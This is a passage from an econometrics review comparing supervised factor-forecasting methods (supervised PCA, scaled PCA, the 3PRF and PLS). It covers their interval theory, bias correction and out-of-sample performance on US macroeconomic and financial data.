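The interval fails because the algorithm missed a factor, so Giglio and colleagues add a condition that every factor matters to at least one of several targets. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of $\alpha'\alpha$ must stay away from zero, where $\alpha$ has one row per target and one column per factor. This requires at least as many targets as factors.

The condition is also slightly stronger than the verbal version. Suppose inflation and output growth both depend only on the sum of a growth factor and a credit factor. Each factor matters to both targets, but neither target responds to the difference between the factors, so the condition fails.

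When the condition holds, they prove that the algorithm finds the right number of factors with probability approaching one. It also recovers all the factors, at the rate given earlier for each extracted factor. The estimated coefficients then differ from those of a regression on the true factors only by an amount of order $1/(qN)+1/T$.

The forecaster can add targets to make the useful predictors easier to find. If industrial production depends on the factor in the example with a coefficient of 1, the useful predictors have covariances of about 1 with production, so the selection finds them easily. The small coefficient for the original target then does no harm. Giglio and colleagues also treat the same variable at horizons of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months as separate targets. This meets the condition only if the factors matter in different proportions at different horizons. Nobody can check the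 condition directly, but three targets are too few to meet it if the panel seems to have five factors.

### With only one target

With one target, the condition can hold only if there is one factor. Hounyo and Li state their interval for supervised scaled PCA for one target and mention several targets in a footnote. In their simulations, however, the interval theory worked well with one target and three factors. With 60 quarters of data, the forecast errors divided by their theoretical standard deviations were close to standard normal. One factor in every design was irrelevant, which suggests that missing an irrelevant factor does little harm. But the relevant factors all had coefficients of 1, so the simulations did not cover the dangerous case of a factor with a small coefficient.

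A forecaster who can't find suitable extra targets can instead build an interval from past forecast errors, by forecasting each past month using only the data available at the time and setting the width from the spread of the errors. These errors include the shock, the estimation error and the effect of any missed factor, so the interval doesn't depend on recovering every factor. The interval is for the outcome, not the infeasible best forecast, and it assumes that the future resembles the test period. Like cross-validation, it is imprecise in short samples, and errors from overlapping 12-month forecasts contain less information than the same number of independent errors.

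### Two sources of variance

For supervised PCA, the estimation error in the forecast has a variance of the form

$$\frac{A}{T}+\frac{B}{qN}.$$

The first term comes from estimating the coefficients from T months. The second comes from the noise left in the latest month's factors after averaging about qN predictors. If qN is much larger than T, the second term is negligible, but Giglio and colleagues keep both because keeping both is more accurate in finite samples.

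Suppose there is one factor with a coefficient of 1, and its value in the latest month is one standard deviation above its average. The selected predictors have loadings of 1, and the shock and the predictors' noise both have variance 1. Then A = 2, half of which comes from estimating the constant, and B = 1.

| Months | Predictors kept | Variance from coefficients | Variance from the factor | 95% interval for the infeasible best forecast | 95% interval for the outcome |
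|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.050 | ±0.57 | ±2.04 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.033 | 0.010 | ±0.41 | ±2.00 |
| 671 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.050 | ±0.45 | ±2.01 |
| 671 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.010 | ±0.22 | ±1.97 |

Error in estimating the coefficients is the larger source of estimation uncertainty in the second row, and error in estimating the factor is larger in the others. With 671 months, keeping more predictors narrows the interval for the infeasible best forecast far more than additional months would. The interval for the outcome hardly changes, because the shock accounts for nearly all of its width. Estimation error matters more to a forecaster who wants to know whether expected inflation has risen than to one who wants a range for next year's inflation.

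Both terms grow in unusual months. If the factor is three standard deviations from its average, A rises to 10, and with 60 months of data the coefficient term is 0.17. B depends on the noise in the latest month, so an estimate of B based on calm years will be too small in a turbulent month.

B is also the harder term to estimate, because it depends on how the noise in the selected predictors is correlated. With 100 predictors there are 4,950 covariances, and an average correlation of only 0.1 would raise the factor's variance in the second row from 0.010 to 0.109. Selection makes correlated noise more likely, because it tends to pick similar series, such as several interest rates.

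### Simulated errors

Giglio and colleagues checked the theory using the earlier simulation with three targets and three factors, the third of which is weak, with 120 months of data and 2,000 predictors. They ran 1,000 simulations, divided each forecast's error by its theoretical standard deviation, and plotted the results.

For supervised PCA, the histograms closely matched the standard normal curve for all three targets. For principal components, they did so for the two targets that depend on strong factors, but the histogram for the third target was visibly distorted. By a rough calculation, this is because noise this large shrinks the third factor's part of the forecast to about two-thirds of its proper size, an error that the variance formula doesn't include. The mean squared distance from the infeasible best forecast for this target was 0.29 for principal components and 0.11 for supervised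 PCA.

Histograms show distortion well, but they do not give the share of 95 percent intervals that contain the true value. The simulation also satisfies the condition on targets by design.

### Bias in the coefficients

The noise in an estimated factor pulls the factor's coefficient toward zero. Jiang and colleagues show that it also biases the coefficients on observed predictors, such as past inflation, that are correlated with the factor. Suppose the noise has a tenth of the factor's variance, and past inflation has a correlation of 0.6 with the factor but no effect of its own. The factor's coefficient then falls from 1 to 0.86, and past inflation gets a coefficient of 0.08 instead of zero.

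This bias matters more for tests of coefficients than for forecast intervals. In the third row of the table above, with 671 months and 20 predictors, the bias is about 0.05 and the coefficient's standard error is 0.04, so a test of the coefficient would be badly off. The interval for the infeasible best forecast is as wide as ±0.45 because it includes the noise in the factor, so a shift of 0.05 hardly affects it.

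Testing coefficients also requires defining the true coefficient, since factors can be rescaled and mixed. Jiang and colleagues compare three definitions that agree in large samples. In a simulation with two strong factors, 50 predictors and 50 periods, the true coefficients on the two factors averaged 1.00 and 1.00 under the first definition, 1.27 and 1.07 under the second, and 0.94 and 0.99 under the third. They prefer the first because it depends only on the true factors and loadings, while the others change with the noise in each sample.

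### Correcting the bias with half panels

For their preferred definition, the bias has no formula that a forecaster could estimate. Jiang and colleagues remove it with a split-panel jackknife:

1. Extract the components from all the predictors and regress the target on them.
2. Split the predictors at random into two halves, and do the same with each half. Match the order and signs of the components to those from the full panel.
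3. Average the coefficients from the two halves over many random splits. They use 100.
4. Double the full-panel coefficients and subtract this average.

Halving the number of predictors roughly doubles both the noise variance of the factor estimates and the bias of the coefficients. If a coefficient is 0.90 with the full panel and averages 0.80 across the halves, the full-panel estimate is about 0.10 too low, and the corrected coefficient is 1.00.

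The correction provably removes all of the leading bias when the factors are strong, but only part of it when they are weak. If all the factors have a strength of 0.8, 26 percent of the bias remains. If the strongest factor has a strength of 0.8 and the weakest 0.6, 59 percent can remain.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The theorem treats half a panel as a smaller panel of the same kind, in which a factor that moves 11 of 122 series would move about 8 of 61. But a random half of a real panel would contain only five or six of the 11 affected series, so halving the panel would still roughly double the bias. In that case, if the noise is uncorrelated across predictors, the correction should remove nearly all of the bias.

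In their simulations, the jackknife reduced the bias substantially, even with weak factors, but it made the estimates moderately more variable when the factors were very weak and the sample was small. Its effect on tests was mixed. They ran tests that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time, using 100 predictors, 100 periods and factor strengths of 0.8 and 0.6.

| Coefficient tested | Without correction | With the jackknife |
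|---|---|---|
| Weaker factor | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Observed predictor | 7.3% | 5.1% |

The correction fixed the test of the observed predictor but made the test of the weaker factor slightly worse. Testing whether all the factors together are irrelevant needs no correction, because there is no bias if that hypothesis is true.

Jiang and colleagues also forecast returns on two-year US bonds from 131 monthly series for 1982–2002. The jackknife raised the coefficient on the second component from 0.13 to 0.19. The t-statistic for the difference between the first two coefficients fell slightly, from 1.75 to 1.55, but this was enough that the difference was no longer significant at the 10 percent level.

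A bootstrap simulates new samples from the estimated model and repeats the estimation on each. It can approximate the whole distribution of the estimates as well as their bias. *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (2025) develops this approach for factors of different strengths and also targets the coefficients that do not depend on the noise.

### Intervals for the three-pass regression filter

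Kelly and Pruitt base their interval on the weights on individual predictors in the 3PRF forecast. They prove that these weights are approximately normal in large samples and give standard errors for them, so the forecaster can also test whether a particular predictor contributes to the forecast. They compute the forecast's standard error from the variances and covariances of the weights alone, whereas a PCR interval needs separate variances for the coefficients and the factors.

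This simple formula accounts for errors in the weights, which correspond to the first source of variance for supervised PCA. It leaves out the second source, the latest month's noise, which adds a variance of order 1/N. Padha and Lee found that Kelly and Pruitt's convergence rate was missing a corresponding term.

The omission is serious when there are many more months than predictors. Suppose one strong factor drives 122 predictors over 671 months, under the same assumptions as in the table above but with loadings that vary across predictors with variance one. Coefficient error contributes a variance of 0.003, and the noise, which the formula omits, contributes 0.008. Even if the formula captures all of the coefficient error, a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the infeasible best forecast only about 69 percent of the time. With 2,000 predictors and 60 months, the noise contributes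 only 0.0005, so omitting it has little effect.

Like the convergence proof, the theory assumes strong factors and the right number of proxies. When the factors are weak and the panel is wide, a supervised factor can also fit the target's noise. The in-sample forecast errors are then too small, and so are the standard errors that depend on them. In the earlier panel of 2,000 pure-noise predictors and 60 months, one PLS factor explained 97 percent of the target's past variance, so an interval based on its in-sample errors would be far too narrow.

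Kelly and Pruitt's other results need further conditions. The coefficients on the factors are approximately normal only if T is small relative to N, which it is not in FRED-MD. The factor estimates are approximately normal if $\sqrt N$ is small relative to T, but Kelly and Pruitt give no standard errors for them. Irrelevant factors make the standard errors hard to compute, because the filter does not estimate those factors and so cannot separate their effects from the noise.

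## How the methods compare on economic and financial data

Tests on real data are needed to show how often supervision improves forecasts, because researchers can build a weak factor into a simulation. The results depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test and on the benchmark used for the supervised method.

### Running a fair comparison

The usual test replays history. For each date in the test period, the researcher does the following:

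1. Take only the data that a forecaster had on that date, in the version published at the time.
2. Repeat every estimation step on those data, including standardizing, removing trends, selecting and scaling predictors, and choosing the tuning parameters.
3. Forecast the target and record the error.
4. Move forward one period and start again, either keeping all past data (an expanding window) or dropping the oldest observation each time (a rolling window).

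Using the data as first published takes more work than any other step. Statistical agencies revise output and employment figures for years, while nobody revises stock prices, interest rates or survey forecasts. A test on today's figures can therefore make output and employment series look more useful than they were at the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the copies of the panel that FRED-MD keeps for each month, but Hounyo and Li used the version available in June 2025 for their whole test.

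Comparing the supervised method with an autoregression, which forecasts the target from its own past, shows whether the predictors add anything. To test whether supervision helps, the method should also be compared with PCR. The PCR forecast should be able to use several components, because comparing one supervised factor with one principal component favors supervision whenever the relevant factor ranks second or lower among the principal components.

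### Out-of-sample R² and tests of equal accuracy

Most studies report an out-of-sample R²,

$$R^2_{OS} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t^{\,b})^2},$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the method's forecast and $\hat y_t^{\,b}$ is the benchmark's. It is negative when the benchmark is more accurate. Some studies report the relative error instead, which is the fraction in the formula, so a relative error of 0.8 is an R² of 20 percent.

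A forecast's R² can depend heavily on the benchmark. Suppose an autoregression has a mean squared error of 60 percent of the target's variance, and a factor forecast has 55 percent. The factor forecast's R² is 45 percent relative to the historical mean but only 8 percent relative to the autoregression.

A small gain may be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between two methods' squared errors on each date and divides the average difference by its standard error. To see how large that standard error can be, suppose the two methods have normal errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. Over P independent forecasts, the standard error of the difference, as a share of the mean squared error, is

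$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{P}}.$$

With 53 quarterly forecasts and a correlation of 0.9 between two methods' forecast errors, the standard error of the ratio of their mean squared errors is 12 percent. A method would have to cut the squared error by about a quarter for luck to be an unlikely explanation. The standard error is larger for forecasts several periods ahead because their errors overlap.

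Comparing forecasts is also harder when one model contains the other, as an autoregression with added factors contains the plain autoregression. If the factors are useless, the two forecasts become nearly identical in large samples, and the usual critical values no longer apply. The larger model also has a larger average squared error, because it estimates unnecessary coefficients. Clark and West's adjustment corrects for this by subtracting the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error.

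Weak loadings make the estimated factors noisier, so tests of equal forecast accuracy may not be valid. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, supplied the theory for applying two of Pitarakis's tests for nested models when loadings are weak. Published comparisons seldom report such tests. The main results of Padha and Lee and of Hounyo and Li, for example, mark the best method for each target but include no test of whether its lead could be due to chance.

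### Tests on standard macroeconomic panels

The original test of the 3PRF covered 14 quarterly US variables from 1960 to 2009, with 108 predictors. The 3PRF and PCR each used one factor, and the 3PRF was more accurate for 11 of the 14 variables. Its largest advantages over PCR were for housing starts (an R² of 26 percent, compared with −4 percent) and consumption (32 percent, compared with 10 percent). R² here measures the gain over a regression on the target's last four values.

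For inflation in the GDP price index, PCR was more accurate than the 3PRF, with 3 percent compared with zero. Using output and money growth as proxies raised the 3PRF to 4.5 percent. Money growth alone gave −1 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from output.

Padha and Lee later forecast four of the same variables with the same two methods, again with one factor each and an adjustment for the target's last four values. Their predictors came from FRED-QD, the quarterly counterpart of FRED-MD. They estimated the models on data from 1963 to 1997, then forecast through 2019 with an expanding window. This table compares the R² of their one-quarter-ahead forecasts.

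| Target | Original test, PCR | Original test, 3PRF | Padha and Lee, PCR | Padha and Lee, 3PRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 45% | 48% | 3% | 5% |
| Exports | 5% | 14% | −1% | −2% |
| Housing starts | −4% | 26% | −23% | −28% |
| GDP inflation | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The two tests agree on the better method only for GDP, and even there their results differ greatly in size. The original test trained on every quarter except the nine around each forecast, so it used data from after the forecast date. Using later data may not explain the gap, because forecasts made only from earlier data reportedly gave similar results. The tests also differ in their predictors, transformations and test period. Forecasters should therefore compare methods within a test, not R² values across tests.

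Padha and Lee repeated the comparison two, three and four quarters ahead. The 3PRF beat PCR in 11 of the 16 combinations of target and horizon, but PCR's forecasts of housing starts, though poor, were better at every horizon. The eigenvalue ratio, which tends to overlook weak factors, had selected a single component for PCR.

Individual predictors mattered much more than either kind of factor. The LASSO on its own beat both plain factor methods in 15 of the 16 cases. Adding a LASSO step to the 3PRF gave the best forecast in nine cases, and adding one to PCR did so in five. For GDP a year ahead, the R² was 12 percent for PCR, 18 percent for the 3PRF and 70 percent for the LASSO.

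An R² of 70 percent beyond what past values predict is implausibly high for ordinary GDP growth a year ahead, and the way Padha and Lee removed trends may explain it. They used a method by Hamilton and Xi, which keeps the part of each series that its own earlier values do not predict. If those earlier values are from two years before, as is common, the detrended value one year ahead includes a year of growth that has already happened by the time of the forecast. The predictors may contain information about that past growth, in which case the R² would overstate how well they predict future growth.

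The original test of supervised dynamic PCA, which adds lags to scaled PCA, used 123 FRED-MD series from July 1962 to December 2019 and evaluated forecasts over the last fifth of the sample. For industrial production one month ahead, the method's mean squared error was about 15 percent below that of PCR. But the test compared the best of 15 versions of the new method with the best of only three versions of PCR, both picked with hindsight, so the new method had more chances to do well by luck.

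The same test gives a fairer comparison between scaled PCA and PCR, since each had three versions and neither was the method being evaluated. Across four targets and horizons of one to five months, scaled PCA had the lower error in six cases, PCR had the lower error in eight, and they tied in the other six. *Scaled PCA*, the original article on the method, reports that it generally gives better macroeconomic forecasts.

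### Tests with hundreds of noisy predictors

Giglio, Xiu and Zhang tested supervised PCA on 127 FRED-MD series combined with the Blue Chip Financial Forecasts, a monthly survey of professional forecasters. Each institution's forecast of each variable at each horizon is a separate predictor, so the survey supplies hundreds of predictors a month. The data cover February 1993 to February 2022. The researchers forecast inflation, industrial production growth and the change in unemployment using a 240-month rolling window, and compared each method with an autoregression.

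Three months ahead, they found the following:

- **Inflation:** The methods could hardly improve on the autoregression. Only supervised PCA did so, and only with a few factors.
- **Industrial production:** The gains over the autoregression were much larger, and supervised PCA generally beat PCR and PLS.
- **Unemployment:** The gains were also large. Several fixed numbers of selected predictors made supervised PCA better than PCR and PLS, but the number that cross-validation chose did not.

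With only FRED-MD and no survey forecasts, supervised PCA did less well relative to the other two methods. PLS then did well for industrial production and unemployment but failed for inflation. The survey forecasts were useful, but many were redundant or noisy, and selection suits such data. The test period starts in 2013, so the three-month forecasts cover only about 36 separate quarters. By the formula above, differences of 15 percent in squared error could easily be due to chance.

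Hounyo and Li used an even wider panel of 1,555 monthly predictors, made up of 126 FRED-MD series and 1,429 series on stock-market factors from 11 countries and regions. They forecast eight quarterly variables one, two, four and eight quarters ahead, from late 2011 to the end of 2024, with a rolling window of 60 quarters. PCR could keep up to ten components, so it was not disadvantaged by being limited to one. The table gives squared errors relative to an autoregression, averaged over the four horizons, for seven of the targets.

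| Target | PCR | PLS | Supervised PCA | Scaled PCA | Supervised scaled PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Inflation | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Industrial production | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Unemployment | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| S&P 500 stock index | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| VIX, an index of expected stock volatility | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
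| Oil price | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Hounyo and Li's own method, supervised scaled PCA, had the lowest average error for every target. Scaled PCA beat it in four of the 16 macroeconomic cases, all of them forecasts one or two quarters ahead. PLS did worse than the autoregression in 12 of the 16, which fits the earlier evidence that PLS overfits when predictors far outnumber periods. Boosting the factors from supervised scaled PCA lowered the error in 22 of the 32 cases, although it had raised the error throughout the simulations.

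Some of these gains over the autoregression may be overstated. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts are nowcasts, and the factor methods sometimes use data from months in the quarter being forecast, while the autoregression uses only earlier quarters. This difference probably explains much of the result for the VIX, where even PCR cut the one-quarter error by 62 percent, because some of the monthly predictors track stock volatility directly. It does not affect comparisons among the factor methods, which all used the same months.

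Supervised scaled PCA also cut the squared error of S&P 500 forecasts four quarters ahead by 48 percent. In the test of supervised dynamic PCA, no method reduced the root mean squared error for next month's S&P 500 return by more than about 1 percent. The horizons and periods differ, but a 48 percent reduction is large enough to suspect the benchmark or the setup before concluding that the stock market is so predictable.

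Hounyo and Li also found, in an earlier article on monthly and quarterly data at a single frequency, that supervised scaled PCA generally did better for both macroeconomic variables and asset prices.

### The results side by side

Dividing each supervised method's squared error by PCR's makes the tests easier to compare, because it removes the differences between their autoregressions. A ratio below 1 means supervision helped. The forecasts are one quarter ahead, except in the test of supervised dynamic PCA, where they are one month ahead.

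| Test | Predictors | Supervised method | Output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test of the 3PRF | 108 | 3PRF | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Padha and Lee | FRED-QD | 3PRF | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Original test of supervised dynamic PCA | 123 | Scaled PCA | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| | | Supervised dynamic PCA | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Hounyo and Li | 1,555 | PLS | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| | | Supervised PCA | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| | | Scaled PCA | 0.80 | 0.81 |
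| | | Supervised scaled PCA | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Output means GDP, or industrial production in the test of supervised dynamic PCA.

In panels of standard size, supervision mostly made a difference of 5 percent or less. The exception, supervised dynamic PCA, had the advantage of hindsight. Gains were larger in the panel with 1,555 predictors. Scaled PCA shows this most clearly because two tests include it. With 123 predictors it was no better than PCR overall, but with 1,555 it beat PCR in all 16 macroeconomic cases. This agrees with the theory, in which scaling and selection help most when there are many useless predictors and few periods. The tests differ in other ways too, but Zhang's comparison with and without the survey forecasts keeps the period and targets fixed and points the same way.

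### How the ranking changes with the horizon

Hounyo and Li's gains for GDP growth were largest a year ahead, when the relative error of supervised scaled PCA was 0.62, compared with 0.83 one quarter ahead and 0.74 eight quarters ahead. Unemployment followed a similar pattern, but for inflation the gain was smallest a year ahead. In Zhang's test with all horizons as joint targets, supervised PCA did well on average at 3, 6 and 12 months but was uneven at 1 and 2 months. Using the other horizons to help select predictors improved the three-month forecasts of unemployment but made those of industrial production slightly worse and those of inflation much worse.

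In this test, the gains from supervised dynamic PCA shrank at longer horizons instead. For consumer prices, the best version had a root mean squared error of 0.031 one month ahead, compared with 0.034 for an autoregression. Four months ahead, the factor methods and the autoregressions all had errors of about 0.034. The definition of the target probably explains part of the difference from Zhang's results. Zhang forecast the total change over the next h months, which averages out much of the monthly noise, while this test forecast the change in one particular month.

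Supervised forecasts also failed badly at some horizons. For unemployment four months ahead, supervised dynamic PCA with one factor had a root mean squared error of 8.8, compared with 2.0 for the autoregression. Scaled PCA with two or three factors had errors of about 4.8 five months ahead, while PCR's errors stayed between 1.8 and 2.0 at every horizon. Choosing among the supervised factors with a LASSO reduced the errors to about 1.9.

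A few extreme months may have caused these failures. The test period begins in mid-2008, just before bank reserves, one of the series in FRED-MD, grew to many times their previous level within a few months. If a method's slopes give weight to such a series, one extreme value can ruin the forecast. PCR gives little weight to a series that seldom moves with the others.

### The 2020 crisis

Padha and Lee left out the pandemic because they considered it unforecastable, and the test of supervised dynamic PCA ends in December 2019. The tests by Zhang and by Hounyo and Li include the pandemic. In Zhang's test, the supervised PCA forecasts missed both the collapse and the recovery. The forecasts changed sharply within a short period, and their intervals widened noticeably.

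Two quarters can decide a comparison of GDP forecasts. US GDP fell by about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about as much in the third. If a forecast missed both quarters by 8 points and each of the other 51 quarters in Hounyo and Li's test by half a point, those two quarters would account for about 90 percent of the total squared error.

This makes the gain for GDP a year ahead hard to interpret. Nobody in mid-2019 could have forecast the collapse from economic data, so every method's error includes it. If a supervised method still has a total error 38 percent smaller than the autoregression's, the autoregression probably made other very large errors, perhaps by extrapolating from the extreme figures of 2020. Avoiding those errors is useful, but trimming the outliers could also achieve that. The results would be easier to judge if they were reported both with and without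 2020 and 2021.

Before March 2020, Hounyo and Li's method mainly selected interest rates and credit spreads. Afterwards, the selection shifted toward measures of real activity and supply, and toward Asian economies with close links to trade and technology. They interpret this shift as the method adapting to a change in the economy.

It may also be a side effect of how the predictors were selected. When both a predictor and the target are eight standard deviations from their averages in the same quarter, that quarter adds as much to their covariance as 64 quarters when both are one standard deviation away. With a 60-quarter window, the series that moved most in spring 2020 will therefore look like the best predictors for years. A forecaster can check for this by selecting the predictors again without the extreme quarters.

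### Comparisons by researchers with no method of their own

Researchers proposing a new method ran most of the tests above. They chose the panel, the targets and the versions to report, and methods that fail to beat the benchmarks are less likely to be published.

Ahn and Bae found, in both actual data and simulations, that one PLS factor often forecasts better than several. In simulations, they compared one PLS factor with PCR using the correct number of components. PLS was more accurate when the factors explained little of the predictors' variation but much of the target's. When the factors explained more of the predictors' variation, PCR was more accurate, though generally only slightly.

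Padha and Lee cite two broader comparisons. Stock and Watson (2012) found that factor forecasts beat several shrinkage methods, and Kim and Swanson (2018) found that they beat many machine learning methods. These results support factor forecasting in general, but they do not show whether to supervise the factors. They also contrast with Padha and Lee's own test, in which the LASSO beat plain factor forecasts almost every time.

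Hounyo and Li invented neither scaled PCA nor supervised PCA, so they had less reason to favor either one in their test than its inventors would. Scaled PCA was more accurate in 14 of the 16 macroeconomic cases. The ranking was mixed for financial targets, and supervised PCA was better for the VIX at all four horizons.

### Better forecasts without a weak factor

A supervised method can forecast better than a benchmark without recovering a weak factor, because it may be finding a strong factor that the benchmark left out. The original test of the 3PRF also forecast annual stock returns, using the price–dividend ratios of 25 portfolios. With one factor each, the 3PRF had an R² of 18 percent and PCR had −6 percent. When a statistical criterion chose the number of components, about five or six on average, PCR reached 22 percent and a two-factor 3PRF reached 18 percent. For dividend growth, the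 3PRF still did better, with 34 percent compared with 26 percent for PCR. These differences are imprecise because there were fewer than 30 forecasts, but they show how much a one-component benchmark can exaggerate the value of supervision.

The gain can also come from individual predictors. A method that chooses or weights predictors by their link to the target will pick up a series whose own movements help the forecast, whether or not a factor drives it. The large gains that Padha and Lee find with the LASSO suggest that such series matter in quarterly US data.

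For inflation, supervised PCA in Zhang's test selected series on output, consumption, interest rates, prices and the stock market, and always included survey forecasts of consumer prices. It often chose the same series from one window to the next. This stability is some further evidence that the selection doesn't rest on chance correlations. However, neighboring windows share nearly all their data, which also makes the selections similar.

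The reason for a gain is also hard to identify in the survey results. Of the 20 institutions with long enough records, only five had their forecasts selected more than 10 percent of the time for each target. Nomura's were selected between 23 and 39 percent of the time, and Swiss Re's 0.1 percent. The frequently selected forecasts may share a weak factor that the rest of the panel barely reflects, or some institutions may just be better at forecasting inflation, in which case selection works by finding good forecasters.
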